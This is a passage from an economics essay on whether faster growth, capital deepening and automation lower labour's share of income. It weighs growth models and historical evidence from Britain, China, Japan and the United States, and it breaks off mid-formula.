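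If the lower estimates of the elasticity are right, however, the measured fall in capital prices should have raised labour's share. At an elasticity of 0.6, a 25 per cent drop in the cost of capital would have raised it by nearly four points. Labour's share of corporate income worldwide fell by five points instead, so other causes would have had to lower it by almost nine.

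## Why faster growth could lower or raise labour's share

The idea that growth lowers labour's share can mean three things, and people often take evidence for one as evidence for another. The acceleration claim is that labour's share falls while growth is speeding up and may recover once the economy has adjusted. The steady-state claim is that an economy that grows permanently faster settles at a lower labour share than one that grows more slowly. The common-cause claim is that some other change, such as a new technology, both raises output and moves income from workers to owners, while growth itself has no effect on the share.

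Suppose growth rises from 2 to 4 per cent a year and stays there for fifty years. If only the acceleration claim is true, labour's share falls at first and later recovers. If the steady-state claim is true, it falls and remains lower. If the common-cause claim is true, the outcome depends on why growth rose. A wave of automation might lower labour's share, while equally fast growth from better schools might leave it unchanged.

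### Permanently faster growth

The steady-state claim sounds like an extension of the argument about capital deepening, since fast-growing economies add capital quickly. In the textbook growth model, however, they end up with less capital relative to output. Each year people save and invest a fraction s of output Y, while a fraction δ of the capital stock K wears out:

change in K = s × Y − δ × K

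In a steady state the capital-output ratio is constant, so capital must grow at the same rate as output, g. The change in K is then g × K, and rearranging gives:

K ÷ Y = s ÷ (g + δ)

Krusell and Smith (2014), in *Is Piketty's “Second Law of Capitalism” Fundamental?*, treat growth of about 3 per cent and depreciation of 5 per cent as reasonable. If people save 24 per cent of output, the capital-output ratio is 0.24 ÷ (0.03 + 0.05), or 3. If growth rises to 7 per cent, the ratio falls to 0.24 ÷ (0.07 + 0.05), or 2. Capital per worker grows faster than before, but the same saving rate now has to provide capital for a much larger increase in output each year.

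The effect on labour's share depends on the elasticity of substitution. Under the formula for capital's share, labour's share rises from 65 per cent to about 68 per cent if the elasticity is 1.25, and falls to about 54 per cent if it is 0.6. It falls in the second case because capital has become scarce and its owners can charge more for it. The yearly return on 100 of capital then roughly doubles, from 11.7 to 22.9.

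So the capital-deepening argument conflicts with the steady-state claim. Capital deepening lowers labour's share only if the elasticity is above one, and in this model permanently faster growth would then raise the share. If the elasticity is below one, faster growth lowers labour's share but capital deepening raises it.

The calculation applies when growth comes from labour-augmenting progress or from more workers. Growth that comes from extra saving raises the capital-output ratio instead of lowering it. If saving rises from 24 to 32 per cent while long-run growth stays at 3 per cent, the ratio climbs from 3 to 4, and the economy grows faster than 3 per cent until it gets there. An investment boom and a technology boom can therefore move labour's share in opposite directions. Both adjustments are slow. With an elasticity of one, the capital-output ratio takes about nine years to cover half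 the distance from 3 to 2, so a decade of fast growth would be a poor test of the steady-state claim.

The weakest assumption in the example is that people save 24 per cent however fast the economy grows. If they saved 36 per cent when growth was 7 per cent, the ratio would stay at 3 and labour's share wouldn't change. Krusell and Smith argue that saving rises with growth when households choose it optimally, and that postwar American data fit this pattern. Alvarez-Cuadrado (2019), in *Savings and growth in neoclassical growth models*, replied that in theory saving could rise or fall with growth, depending on how willing people are to shift consumption from one year to another.

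The result can still hold when households choose how much to save. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so they require a higher interest rate before they will. Suppose all four extra points of growth are in income per head, and each raises the interest rate by two points. The return on capital after depreciation then rises by eight points. Labour's share ends at about 57 per cent with an elasticity of 0.6 and about 69 per cent with an elasticity of 1.25, not far from the results with fixed saving.

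### Piketty's argument about slow growth

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014), Thomas Piketty predicted that slow growth would raise capital's share. His "second fundamental law of capitalism" holds that the ratio of capital to net income (income after depreciation) tends towards the net saving rate divided by the growth rate. Capital's share of net income is that ratio multiplied by the return on capital. If growth halves while the saving rate and the return stay the same, capital's share doubles.

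Krusell and Smith object to Piketty's assumption about saving. In the example with 3 per cent growth, net saving is 10.6 per cent of net income, and both formulas give capital worth about 3.5 years of net income. If growth drops to 1 per cent and people go on saving 24 per cent of gross output, capital rises to 5 years of net income. If they instead keep the net rate at 10.6 per cent, as Piketty assumes, capital rises to 10.6 years. But to do that they would have to raise gross saving from 24 to 42 per cent of output, and as growth approached zero they would have to save everything they produced, which Krusell and Smith reasonably find implausible. Kumar, in *Capital in the Twenty First Century after Capital in the Twenty First Century* (2025), adds that the law doesn't generalise to a larger sample of countries, because many big economies have high ratios of wealth to income despite growing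 at very different rates.

The other difficulty is that slower growth lowers the return on capital. Rognlie (2016) and Raval both point out that capital's share therefore rises in Piketty's model only if the elasticity is high enough to limit that fall. The condition is stricter for net income, because depreciation takes the same amount from each unit of capital however low the gross return goes, so the net return falls proportionally further. With gross saving at 24 per cent and an elasticity of 1.25, a slowdown from 3 to 1 per cent raises capital's share of gross income from 35 to 37 per cent, but lowers its share of net income from 23.5 to 21.3 per cent. For the net share to rise, the elasticity would have to be above about 1.6. *The Piketty Transition*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, similarly finds that zero growth widens the income gap between workers and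 capitalists only if the elasticity is considerably greater than one.

In remarks reproduced in Equitable Growth's *On the Elasticity of Capital-Labor Substitution* (2015), Piketty said that an elasticity slightly above one would be enough to produce the recent trends, but that he found weaker unions, globalisation and competition between countries for investment more plausible explanations.

### Pay that lags behind productivity

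When productivity growth speeds up, labour's share falls if pay is slow to respond, whatever the elasticity. Pay may be slow to respond because firms and workers often fix it for a year or more based on past experience.

Suppose pay follows productivity with a delay of two years, and productivity growth rises from 1 to 3 per cent. Pay keeps growing at 1 per cent for two years, and labour's share falls from 65 to about 62.5 per cent. Pay then grows at 3 per cent too, but it is still two years behind. The share therefore stays down for as long as growth stays fast, unless workers start to expect the faster growth and bargain for it in advance, or firms short of staff bid up pay. The effect of a simple delay is modest, since it would take a delay of almost six years to lower labour's share by seven points, about as much as it has fallen in the United States since 1946.

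The development economist Arthur Lewis (1954) gave a reason why pay might lag behind output for decades. In *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour*, he described poor countries where farming, petty trade and casual work occupied far more people than they needed. Employers in what he called the capitalist sector, such as factories, mines and plantations, could hire as many of these people as they wanted by paying somewhat more than a peasant could earn, usually 30 per cent or more by Lewis's estimate. Because so many others would take the job, the wage didn't have to rise when output per worker did. The owners kept the gains, reinvested part of them, and hired more people at the same wage.

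A small example shows how far this could lower labour's share. Out of 100 workers, 90 live by subsistence farming and produce 1 unit each, which they consume. The other 10 work in factories, where each produces 2.6 units and earns 1.3. Total income is 116, profits are 13, and labour's share is 89 per cent. If the factories expand until they employ 50 people, total income rises to 180 and profits to 65, so labour's share drops to 64 per cent, even though pay and productivity in each sector are unchanged. If output per factory worker also rises by a quarter while the wage stays at 1.3, labour's share drops to 54 per cent. Nobody's pay has fallen, and the 40 people who moved to the factories earn 30 per cent more than they did as farmers.

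Causation runs both ways in this model. Lewis wanted to explain how a country that saves 4 or 5 per cent of its income comes to save 12 to 15 per cent. He argued that nearly all saving comes out of profits, so a rise in the profit share pays for the investment that makes the economy grow. Fast growth alongside a falling labour share would fit the model, but the fall would be a cause of the growth as well as a result of it.

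The process ends when the surplus workers run out. From then on, firms must pay more to attract people from the subsistence sector, wages rise in both sectors, and profits grow more slowly (St John 2025, *Lewis Model of Economic Development*). Lewis therefore supports the acceleration claim for one stage of development, and he expressly excluded Britain and north-west Europe, where labour was already scarce.

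Phenomenal World's *Against the Lewis Model* (2026) disputes the model's claim that the surplus of workers eventually runs out. Drawing on Marx, it argues that firms respond to rising wages by mechanising, which creates a new surplus however slowly the population grows. If so, labour's share might never recover, and the model would apply to rich countries too. But mechanisation would then be keeping wages down, and its effects don't depend on how fast the economy is growing.

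### A model in which slower growth lowers labour's share

Grossman, Helpman and colleagues (2021), in *Endogenous Education and Long-Run Factor Shares*, reach the opposite conclusion to the steady-state claim, even though they assume an elasticity below one. In their model, a permanent slowdown in productivity growth lowers labour's share, and a permanent acceleration raises it. Unlike the textbook model, theirs lets people choose how long to study and treats education and capital as complements, meaning that a more skilled workforce makes firms want more equipment relative to hours of work.

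When productivity growth slows, people expect smaller income gains, so they are willing to save at a lower interest rate. Grossman and colleagues assume that the interest rate falls by more than wage growth does. This makes education more attractive. Students give up pay now for higher pay later, and the lower interest rate raises the present value of that later pay by more than slower wage growth reduces it.

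People therefore aim for more education than they otherwise would at the same level of technology. Their skills raise firms' demand for capital, so capital becomes scarce relative to what the workforce could use. With an elasticity below one, this scarcity lowers labour's share. In the simple model with fixed saving and the same low elasticity, a slowdown makes capital more abundant and raises labour's share. The response of education is strong enough to reverse that result.

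The algebra makes it clear how much depends on the interest rate. Let x be the growth rate of labour's efficiency, z that of capital's efficiency (including the effect of cheaper capital goods), r the interest rate and d the death rate. Let v measure how much education adds to labour's effectiveness, and u how much it adds to the need for capital. In the long run:

capital's share ÷ labour's share = (v + x − r − d) ÷ (u − z)

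In one version of the calibration, v is 0.164, u is 0.132, x and z are both 0.011, r is 0.10 and d is 0.0095. The right-hand side is then 0.54, so capital's share is 35 per cent. If x falls by one percentage point and r therefore falls by two, capital's share rises to about 38 per cent. If x falls but r stays at 0.10, capital's share falls to about 31 per cent.

An industry or region that grows slowly has no noticeable effect on the national interest rate, so the second calculation applies to it. The model predicts that faster growth goes with a lower labour share across industries and regions, but with a higher one across long periods in the history of a whole economy. In *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, Grossman and Oberfield (2021) warn more generally that comparisons between firms, industries or regions leave out whatever changes for all of them at once, including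 interest rates, average wages and the state of technology. A small country that borrows at the world interest rate would presumably behave more like a region.

Grossman, Helpman and colleagues give the fullest calibration in an earlier version of the work, *The Productivity Slowdown and the Declining Labor Share* (2018). They matched the model to the United States before its productivity slowdown, with labour productivity growing at 2.4 per cent a year, a 10 per cent return on schooling, and time in education rising across generations by 0.88 years per decade. They then reduced growth by about one percentage point. They could not determine u, the strength of the link between education and capital, precisely, so they tried three values. Two follow from assumptions about past technical progress, and they estimated the third from differences in pay growth and labour's share across American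 states and industries.

| Basis for the link between education and capital | Labour's share if labour-augmenting progress slows | Labour's share if capital-augmenting progress slows |
|---|---|---|
| Past progress equally fast for labour and capital | 61.7% | 61.0% |
| Estimate from states and industries | 62.7% | 62.2% |
| Past progress mostly capital-augmenting | 63.5% | 63.2% |

Labour's share starts at 65 per cent in every case, so the fall is between 1.5 and 4 points. Grossman and colleagues concluded in 2018 that a slowdown of this size could account for about half of the worldwide decline. The first version, by Sampson, Grossman and colleagues (2017), put the possible contribution at between half and all of the American decline. The article published in 2021 suggests only that the slowdown could be a partial explanation.

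That caution is justified because estimates of u from states and industries range from 0.056 to 0.52, depending on the period and the pay data, and the effect shrinks as u grows. The result also requires interest rates to respond more than one for one to growth. If they responded less, a slowdown would raise labour's share.

Schooling is another difficulty, because gains in American education slowed sharply for people born after about 1947, whereas the model seems to require more education. Grossman and colleagues answer that when technological progress slows, people aim for more schooling at a given level of technology, but that target rises more slowly over time. This explanation works if capital-augmenting progress slowed. In one calibration, the increase in schooling drops to 0.20 years per decade, close to the 0.16 in the data. The explanation doesn't work if only labour-augmenting progress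 slowed, because schooling would have kept rising at its old pace.

The immediate effects in the model can also differ from the lasting ones. When Grossman and colleagues simulated a slowdown, labour's share rose slightly at first and then fell to its lower long-run level. An acceleration would presumably lower the share slightly at first and then raise it to a higher long-run level, so the acceleration claim could be true and the steady-state claim false in the same economy. They place little weight on these early movements because people in the model can adjust their capital and schooling without cost or delay.

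In the model, people study more when capital gets cheaper, and their extra skills raise capital's share. A researcher who ignores education will attribute this rise to firms replacing workers with machines, and will overestimate the elasticity. Grossman and colleagues criticise Karabarbounis and Neiman's estimate of 1.25 on these grounds. In the 2018 model, Karabarbounis and Neiman's method would yield an elasticity of one even though the true figure, with education held constant, was lower.

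### Growth and labour's share with a common cause

Karabarbounis favours a version of the common-cause claim. He thinks the most plausible causes of the decline in labour's share are technological, with computing and automation acting through the cost of capital and the structure of markets. These technologies also raise output, but the growth itself doesn't lower the share, so slowing the economy by other means would not restore it.

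The way economists measure productivity can also link a falling labour share to slower measured productivity growth, as Dietz Vollrath argues in Equitable Growth's *Labor's Share, Profits, and the Productivity Slowdown*. Economists usually calculate total factor productivity growth by taking output growth and subtracting the growth of capital and labour, each weighted by its share of income. Suppose output grows by 3 per cent, capital by 4 and labour by 1. Productivity growth is then 0.95 per cent if labour's share is 65 per cent, but 0.80 per cent if it is 60 per cent. If the lost five points went to economic profit, the lower figure is wrong, because profit doesn't measure how much capital contributes to output. Part of any correlation between slow productivity growth and a falling labour share may therefore come from the way productivity is measured.

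Predictions about labour's share have to specify the source of growth because the effect depends heavily on it. The first two columns of predictions below assume fixed saving and unchanged education, and the last follows Grossman and colleagues. Unlike the other sources, automation moves tasks from people to machines. This directly lowers labour's share whatever the elasticity, unless new tasks for people make up for it.

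| Source of faster growth | Elasticity above one | Elasticity below one | Elasticity below one, education adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting progress | Rises | Falls | Rises |
| Cheaper capital goods | Falls | Rises | No lasting change after a single fall in price; rises if prices fall faster for good |
| Automation | Falls | Falls | Not modelled |

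## Labour's share in periods of fast and slow growth

In theory, faster growth can raise or lower labour's share, so the answer has to come from the historical record. Britain's industrial revolution and China's boom after 1995 seem to show growth lowering the share. The postwar boom in the rich countries and the slower decades after it show the opposite pattern.

### Britain's industrial revolution

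In 1845 Friedrich Engels described English industrialists growing rich while their workers stayed poor, and *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) names the period after him. By Allen's figures, output per worker rose 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years output per worker rose 90 per cent and wages 123 per cent. Labour's share fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth, then returned to its earlier level by about 1900. It recovered even though growth barely slowed, with output per worker growing 1.12 per cent a year between 1830 and 1860 and 1.03 per cent between 1860 and 1900. Allen's account therefore fits the acceleration claim, that the share falls while growth is speeding up, much better than the steady-state claim, that it stays low for as long as growth is fast.

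Allen explains the pause with a growth model in which only the owners of land and capital save and firms can hardly substitute capital for labour (the elasticity of substitution is about 0.2). New technology raised the growth of labour's efficiency from 0.4 per cent a year before 1801 to 1.3 per cent after it. But every new industrial job also needed equipment, housing and a share of a town's infrastructure, and Britain had too little capital to provide them. Because capital was scarce, the yearly profit rate climbed from about 10 per cent to over 20. Capitalists saved roughly a fifth of their profits, so higher profits paid for more investment, which rose from 6 per cent of output in 1760 to 11 per cent in the 1830s. By mid-century the capital stock had caught up with the technology, and wages began to rise with output.

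He calibrated the model only to the division of income in 1770 and 1860, yet it reproduces the timing of the changes in between. He also rejected Arthur Lewis's model, in which surplus farm workers hold wages down, as an explanation for Britain. Only 36 per cent of the British workforce was in agriculture in 1801, compared with 75 to 80 per cent in the countries Lewis had in mind, and British wages were among the highest in the world.

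Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes that labour's share fell in the first half of the nineteenth century. His main objection is that Allen measured pay in consumer prices, whereas labour's share depends on pay in output prices. The two diverged because Britain produced and exported cotton cloth, which got cheaper every year. Between 1801 and 1840, British export prices fell by 44 per cent relative to import prices. Using newer estimates of national output, Crafts finds that output per worker rose by 44 per cent between 1770 and 1840. Over the same period, pay rose by 27 per cent in consumer prices but by 40 per cent in output prices.

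The table compares labour's share of GDP in Allen's data (ten-year averages, as Crafts tabulates them), in Crafts's own calculation, and in an estimate by the economic historian Gregory Clark.

| Year | Allen | Crafts | Clark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 56.5% | 61.0% | 58.4% |
| 1800 | 55.8% | 55.8% | 57.7% |
| 1830 | 49.9% | 60.7% | 62.4% |
| 1860 | 44.4% | 60.2% | 65.1% |

Crafts has the stronger case. Allen anticipated the objection about prices and repeated his calculation in the prices of the time, finding that labour's share fell from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841. But that check relied on older estimates of national output. Allen's later research, based on tables of income by social class, puts labour's share at 56.6 per cent in both 1798 and 1846. Crafts uses the same earnings data as Allen, so his result does not depend on a more favourable view of wages. Humphries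 and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages*, argue that such data understate workers' earnings in this period, and on their estimates labour's share would have been higher still.

On Crafts's figures, capital's share of income rose from 17 per cent in 1770 to 31 per cent in 1860, but almost all of that gain came at the expense of landowners, whose rents fell from 22 per cent of income to 8.5 per cent. Labour's overall share held steady, though earnings collapsed in particular trades. Handloom weavers earned 276 pence a week in 1805 and 75 pence in 1830, after the power loom had arrived.

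If Crafts is right, Britain's Industrial Revolution, the most famous example used to argue that faster growth lowers labour's share, does not support that claim. Labour's share fell by five percentage points between 1770 and 1800, when output per worker was growing by 0.43 per cent a year, and hardly changed between 1830 and 1860, when it was growing by 0.92 per cent. Kushnarev's *Labour market concentration since the British Industrial Revolution* uses a series without housing in which labour's share rises from about 60 per cent in the mid-eighteenth century towards 70 per cent in the 2000s, though the early figures depend on assumptions about the self-employed.

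### China after 1995

China's economy grew by about 10 per cent a year between 1995 and 2007. Over those years, labour's share fell from 51.4 to 42.4 per cent of GDP, according to Monthly Review. It had risen to 45.6 per cent by 2012, after growth slowed from about 14 per cent in 2007 to about 8 per cent and labour unrest spread.

Official statistics put the fall in labour's share in China at 12.45 points, more than the Monthly Review figures do. In *The factor income distribution in China*, Bai and Qian (2010) found that 5.25 of those points, recorded between 2003 and 2004, were a statistical artefact. The remaining fall of about 7 points in twelve years is still faster than any in the American record.

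Much of the remainder came from people leaving the land. Bai and Qian attribute 61 per cent of the fall between 1995 and 2003 to changes in the mix of industries, mainly the shrinking weight of agriculture. Farming families have few assets, and the accounts treated most of their income as pay. A factory owner keeps part of the output as profit, so the move from farms to factories lowered labour's share, as in Lewis's model. *Unbalanced Economic Growth and Uneven National Income Distribution* instead emphasises capital deepening. Between 1995 and 2007 physical capital grew steadily, while the growth of workers' skills slowed and the supply of unskilled labour shrank. That explanation requires a high elasticity of substitution, which most researchers don't find.

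The timing suggests that fast growth itself didn't cause the decline in labour's share. China had also grown by about 10 per cent a year between 1978 and 1995, before the long decline began. Growth didn't speed up in the mid-1990s, and for several years after 1997 it was slower than before. More likely causes are things that changed in those years, such as the reform of state-owned firms that had kept on more workers than they needed.

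The recovery is also only loosely related to slower growth. KeAi's *Changes in Labor Income Share of China* (2025), a summary of research on individual firms, puts the turning point in 2008. The researchers had to switch from a survey of industrial firms to a tax survey that same year, so they can't date the turn precisely, but the national figures moved the same way. China still grew by more than 9 per cent a year on average between 2008 and 2012. A rising labour share during such fast growth is hard to reconcile with the steady-state claim, but it fits Lewis's prediction that wages start to catch up once firms begin to run short of surplus workers.

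### Japan and Korea

Labour's share of income in Japan fell as growth slowed, when it should have recovered if fast growth lowers it. The economy grew by about 9 per cent a year until the early 1970s, then by about 4 per cent, and by only about 1 per cent from the early 1990s. *The driving forces behind the falling labour share and persistent unemployment* (2011) describes a fall in labour's share since the mid-1970s, which began roughly when the boom ended and continued through the slump of the 1990s. Fukao, Ito and Perugini, in *A Microeconomic Analysis of the Declining Labor Share in Japan*, also find a significant decline over three decades of persistent stagnation. Because workers got a smaller share of an economy that was barely growing, their real wages rose little, by a total of 1.2 per cent between 2010 and 2018 according to RIETI's *Reasons for the Long-term Stagnation of Wages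 in Japan*.

Korea looks more like China. It grew by about 6 per cent a year between 1980 and 2019, three times as fast as Japan, and Karabarbounis finds that its labour share fell too. This fits the claim that faster growth lowers labour's share, but the share also fell in slow-growing Japan. Together, the two cases suggest that causes common to both countries, such as cheaper capital goods, matter more than their growth rates.

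### The postwar boom and the slower decades

The United States has the best data, and they show nearly the opposite of the claim that faster growth lowers labour's share. The next table compares average real GDP growth, from the official accounts, with the trend in three of Karabarbounis's measures of that share.

| Period | Real GDP growth per year | Labour's share, whole economy | Labour's share, corporations only | Median of six measures |
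|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–70 | about 3.7% | −0.2 points per decade | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| 1971–95 | about 3.1% | −1.6 | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| 1996–2022 | about 2.5% | −1.8 | −3.3 | −2.2 |

During the boom the share was almost flat. The fall of 0.2 points a decade is smaller than its own margin of error. As growth slowed, the decline got steeper. (The years from 1929 to 1945 are little help, because the whole-economy measure rises by 3 points a decade while the corporate one falls by 3.2.)

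The corporate column gives reason to doubt that slow growth lowers labour's share. American productivity growth slowed sharply around 1973, but the corporate share held steady for another two decades. It began to fall only after the mid-1990s, during a burst of faster productivity growth driven by computing, and it kept falling when that burst ended. If the slowdown caused the fall, the effect took more than two decades to appear. Automation, import competition, market power and weaker unions all fit the timing better, at least for part of the decline.

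The boom years look much the same in Europe. *Labor share and growth in the long run* (Charpe, Bridji and McAdam, 2019) compiles labour's share of income after depreciation for the United States from 1898, Britain from 1856 and France from 1896, all ending in 2010. Between 1950 and 1974, when all three countries grew unusually fast, the share averaged 77 per cent in Britain and the United States and 78 per cent in France. Before 1940 it had averaged 73 per cent in each. After 1993 it averaged 76 per cent in France and the United States and was back to 73 per cent in Britain.

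Labour's smoothed share peaked in 1975 in Britain and in 1980 in France and the United States, some years after growth had slowed. Charpe and colleagues link the high shares of the 1970s to low unemployment and to contracts that tied pay to prices. Slow adjustment of pay would also produce high shares, because pay that lags behind productivity when growth speeds up should run ahead of it for a while when growth slows. The 1970s are probably the best historical support for the claim that accelerating growth lowers labour's share, although the evidence is of a rising share after a slowdown.

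### What the statistical studies estimate

Comparing individual episodes makes it easy to pick the convenient ones, so several economists have looked for a systematic relationship. Of the three studies below, two estimate the effect of labour's share on growth, and the third relates the share to how rich a country is. None isolates the effect of faster growth on labour's share.

In *Economic growth and the functional distribution of income*, Bongers (2021) used data on 50 countries between 1980 and 2017 and found that labour's share rises with income per head up to about $8,650 (in 2011 dollars), then falls. Her other specifications put the turning point between about $6,700 and $9,400. On her main estimates, labour's share falls by nearly 4 percentage points when a country's income per head doubles from $20,000 to $40,000. This doubling would take 35 years at 2 per cent growth and about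 18 years at 4 per cent, so if the relationship were causal, faster growth would make the decline happen sooner.

There are good reasons to doubt that this relationship is causal. The model gives each country its own baseline but does not adjust for changes that affected every country in the same year. Rich countries got richer after 1980 while their labour shares fell, and the regression will attribute that fall to income even if cheap computers or Chinese imports caused it. The choice of countries is also a problem, as Bongers acknowledges. Her source, the Penn World Table, often repeats one figure for years where it has no real data. For instance, FRED's *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices for China* has the same value, 59.2 per cent, every year from 1952 to 1958. Bongers dropped the countries with the longest runs of this kind, which made the data better but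 the sample less representative. China, which is in the sample, did roughly the opposite of what the curve predicts. Its labour share fell while its income was mostly below the turning point and recovered as its income passed that point.

American history gives some support to the rising part of the curve. Bongers cites older estimates in which labour's share rose from about 43 per cent in 1870 to 48 per cent in 1910, and employees' pay rose from 55 per cent of income in 1900 to 67 per cent in 1957. The second increase is partly due to farmers taking factory jobs and so being counted as employees.

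Charpe and colleagues asked how growth responds to labour's share over different time horizons. They used wavelet analysis to split the data into short, medium and long cycles, then compared labour's share with growth in GDP per head at each length. In American cycles of two to four years, a labour share one point higher goes with growth 1.9 points slower. In movements lasting more than 32 years, it goes with growth about 0.15 points faster. The relationship also changes from negative to positive in France, but in Britain it does so only when the nineteenth century is excluded. For the three countries together, after allowing for investment, inflation, income and the world wars, a labour share one point higher goes with long-run growth 0.1 points faster.

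The short-run result is more solid, and it can be read as an effect of growth on the share. Firms keep staff they don't need during a recession because hiring and training are costly, so output falls more than the wage bill and labour's share rises. In the recovery, output rebounds before the wage bill and the share falls, which is the acceleration claim on the scale of a business cycle.

The long-run result rests on much less evidence, because the cycles in labour's share last 30 to 50 years and a century of data holds only two or three of them, however many annual observations the regression uses. Charpe and colleagues argue that the share drives growth, since it peaks about a quarter of a cycle before growth does. But they concede that a quarter-cycle lead cannot be distinguished from a three-quarter-cycle lag. With a 40-year cycle, the share could lead growth by ten years or follow it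 by thirty.

In *Growth is wage-led in the long run*, a University of Utah working paper, Barrales-Ruiz, Mendieta-Muñoz and colleagues (2025) used only US quarterly data, from 1948 to 2023. They first divided the period into seven blocks of about eleven years and found that growth was 0.24 points slower in blocks where labour's share was one point lower. They then estimated a model that separates temporary movements from a long-run relationship between growth, labour's share and unemployment, and lets that relationship change over time. In this model, growth is 0.25 to 0.40 points slower when labour's share is one point lower.

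Barrales-Ruiz and colleagues take this to mean that a falling share slows growth, either because workers spend more of their income than owners do or because cheap labour gives firms less reason to raise productivity. When they replaced GDP growth with consumption growth, the result was about as strong. As they point out, this was likely, since consumption is the largest part of GDP. When they used productivity growth instead, the result was weaker, and clear only after 2000.

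The study also assumes the direction of cause. The researchers wrote the long-run relationship as an equation for growth, but it can be solved for labour's share instead. Solved that way, growth one percentage point slower goes with a labour share 2.5 to 4 points lower at a given rate of unemployment. Grossman, Helpman and colleagues' model of education attributes a fall of 1.5 to 4 points to a slowdown of about that size, so the estimates are also consistent with growth driving the share. They are consistent with neither affecting the other as well, since both have drifted down since the war. The statistical standard is also lenient, with uncertainty bands that cover 68 per cent of the probability where economists usually want 90 or 95. Even with these narrower bands, the effect on growth is indistinguishable from zero between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s.

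### The three growth claims against the record

The evidence supports a modest version of the claim that accelerating growth lowers labour's share. The share usually falls in the early years of a recovery, and it rose for a time when growth slowed in the 1970s. Support for the idea that a lasting acceleration can hold the share down for decades comes almost entirely from Britain, where better data have weakened Allen's evidence. China doesn't provide such support, because its growth was already fast before labour's share began to fall.

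The record counts against the steady-state claim. In the United States, Britain and France, labour's share was high and nearly stable during the decades of fastest growth, while Japan's kept falling when growth almost stopped. Strong unions and full employment may have held the share up during the postwar boom and hidden the effect of growth, but that would mean growth had a weaker influence than they did. The record doesn't establish the opposite claim either, because the boom happened in all three countries at once and for related reasons, so it is little more than a single observation.

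The common-cause claim is that some other change raises output and lowers labour's share at the same time. China's move from farms to factories is at least one convincing example. The claim is compatible with almost any correlation between growth and labour's share, so it can't be tested with growth rates. Testing it means starting with a particular cause, such as the arrival of industrial robots, and comparing the places and industries it reached with those it did not.

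## How automation lowers labour's share

Automation means that machines take over tasks that only people could do before. A car factory automates when it replaces its welders with robots, but not when it replaces old robots with faster ones. Automation tends to lower labour's share whatever the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. The effect of adding or improving machines for tasks that machines already do depends on that elasticity.

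### The task model

Economists study this difference with the task model, which divides production into separate tasks. *Automation* (Restrepo, 2023) gives the example of making a car, for which a firm has to design the car, buy parts, assemble them and weld them. The firm gives each task to people or machines, whichever does it more cheaply, but some tasks have no suitable machine. Spending on tasks that people do becomes labour income, and spending on tasks that machines do becomes capital income. Automation happens when a machine becomes available for a task that had none.

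Suppose making a product requires ten tasks that all cost the same. Machines do four and people do six, so labour's share is 60 per cent. If machines take over one more task at the same cost, people do five and labour's share falls to 50 per cent.

A firm would normally automate the task only if the machine were cheaper than the workers, so suppose it costs 20 per cent less. After automating, the firm spends less on the task if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, and more if it is above one. The table compares this case with one in which the firm automates nothing new but its four existing machines become 20 per cent cheaper. Wages are constant in both cases.

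| Elasticity between tasks | Labour's share if a fifth task is automated | Labour's share if the four existing machines get cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 62.6% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 48.8% | 54.5% |

Automation lowers labour's share in all three rows, whereas cheaper machines raise it in the top row and lower it in the bottom row. Neither a lower elasticity nor a cheaper machine can reverse the fall caused by automation. Even if the new machine were free and all spending went to the other nine tasks, people would do five of those nine, and labour's share would be 55.6 per cent.

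Across the whole economy, wages also respond to automation. If the price of machines relative to output stays the same, labour's share settles at 51.1 per cent with an elasticity of 0.5 and at 47.5 per cent with an elasticity of 2. Restrepo cautions that it is harder to tell whether automation raises or lowers labour's share nationally than at a single firm, because automation also moves income between firms and industries.

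Karabarbounis likens automation to a rise in a, the weight on capital in the production function used earlier for capital deepening. A higher weight raises capital's share whatever the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Most estimates of that elasticity are below one, which counts against the theory that cheaper capital goods lowered labour's share, but not against the theory that automation did.

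### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) argue in *The Race between Man and Machine* that economies also create new versions of existing tasks, which people do better than machines. If technology only moved tasks from people to machines, labour's share should have been falling since the first spinning machines. Suppose a more complex task that only people can do replaces one of the five machine tasks in the example. People again do six tasks out of ten, and labour's share returns to 60 per cent.

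*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) divides technology's effect on the demand for labour into three parts. In the displacement effect, machines take over tasks from workers, which lowers labour's share. In the productivity effect, production gets cheaper and output grows, which raises demand for workers in their remaining tasks. In the reinstatement effect, new tasks for workers raise labour's share.

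The productivity effect can restore workers' total pay without restoring their share. If output is 100 and automation cuts the wage bill from 60 to 50, a 20 per cent rise in output brings the wage bill back to 60. But output is now 120, so labour's share is still 50 per cent.

To estimate these effects for the United States, Acemoglu and Restrepo measured how labour's share changed in each industry. They subtracted the change they would expect from movements in wages and the cost of capital, assuming an elasticity of 0.8, and attributed the rest to changes in the division of tasks between labour and capital. They counted this remainder as displacement if it lowered labour's share over a five-year window, and as reinstatement if it raised the share.

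| Period | Effect of displacement on labour demand, per year | Effect of new tasks on labour demand, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–87 | −0.48% | +0.47% |
| 1987–2017 | −0.70% | +0.35% |

Displacement and the creation of new tasks cancelled out over the four decades to 1987. After that, displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, and the creation of new tasks slowed. The slowdown in new tasks accounts for about a third of the deterioration. A net loss of 0.35 per cent a year adds up to about 10 per cent over thirty years. From a labour share of 65 per cent, that is a fall of about 6.5 points, nearly as much as the postwar decline in Karabarbounis's pooled estimate.

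### Better machines as an offsetting force

Better machines, like new tasks, can keep automation from lowering labour's share. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2026) distinguishes automation and new tasks from progress that makes workers or machines more productive. When tasks are gross complements, better machines raise labour's share, as in the top row of the first table.

Jones and Liu (2022), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, combine this effect with automation in one formula:

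capital's share = β ÷ Z

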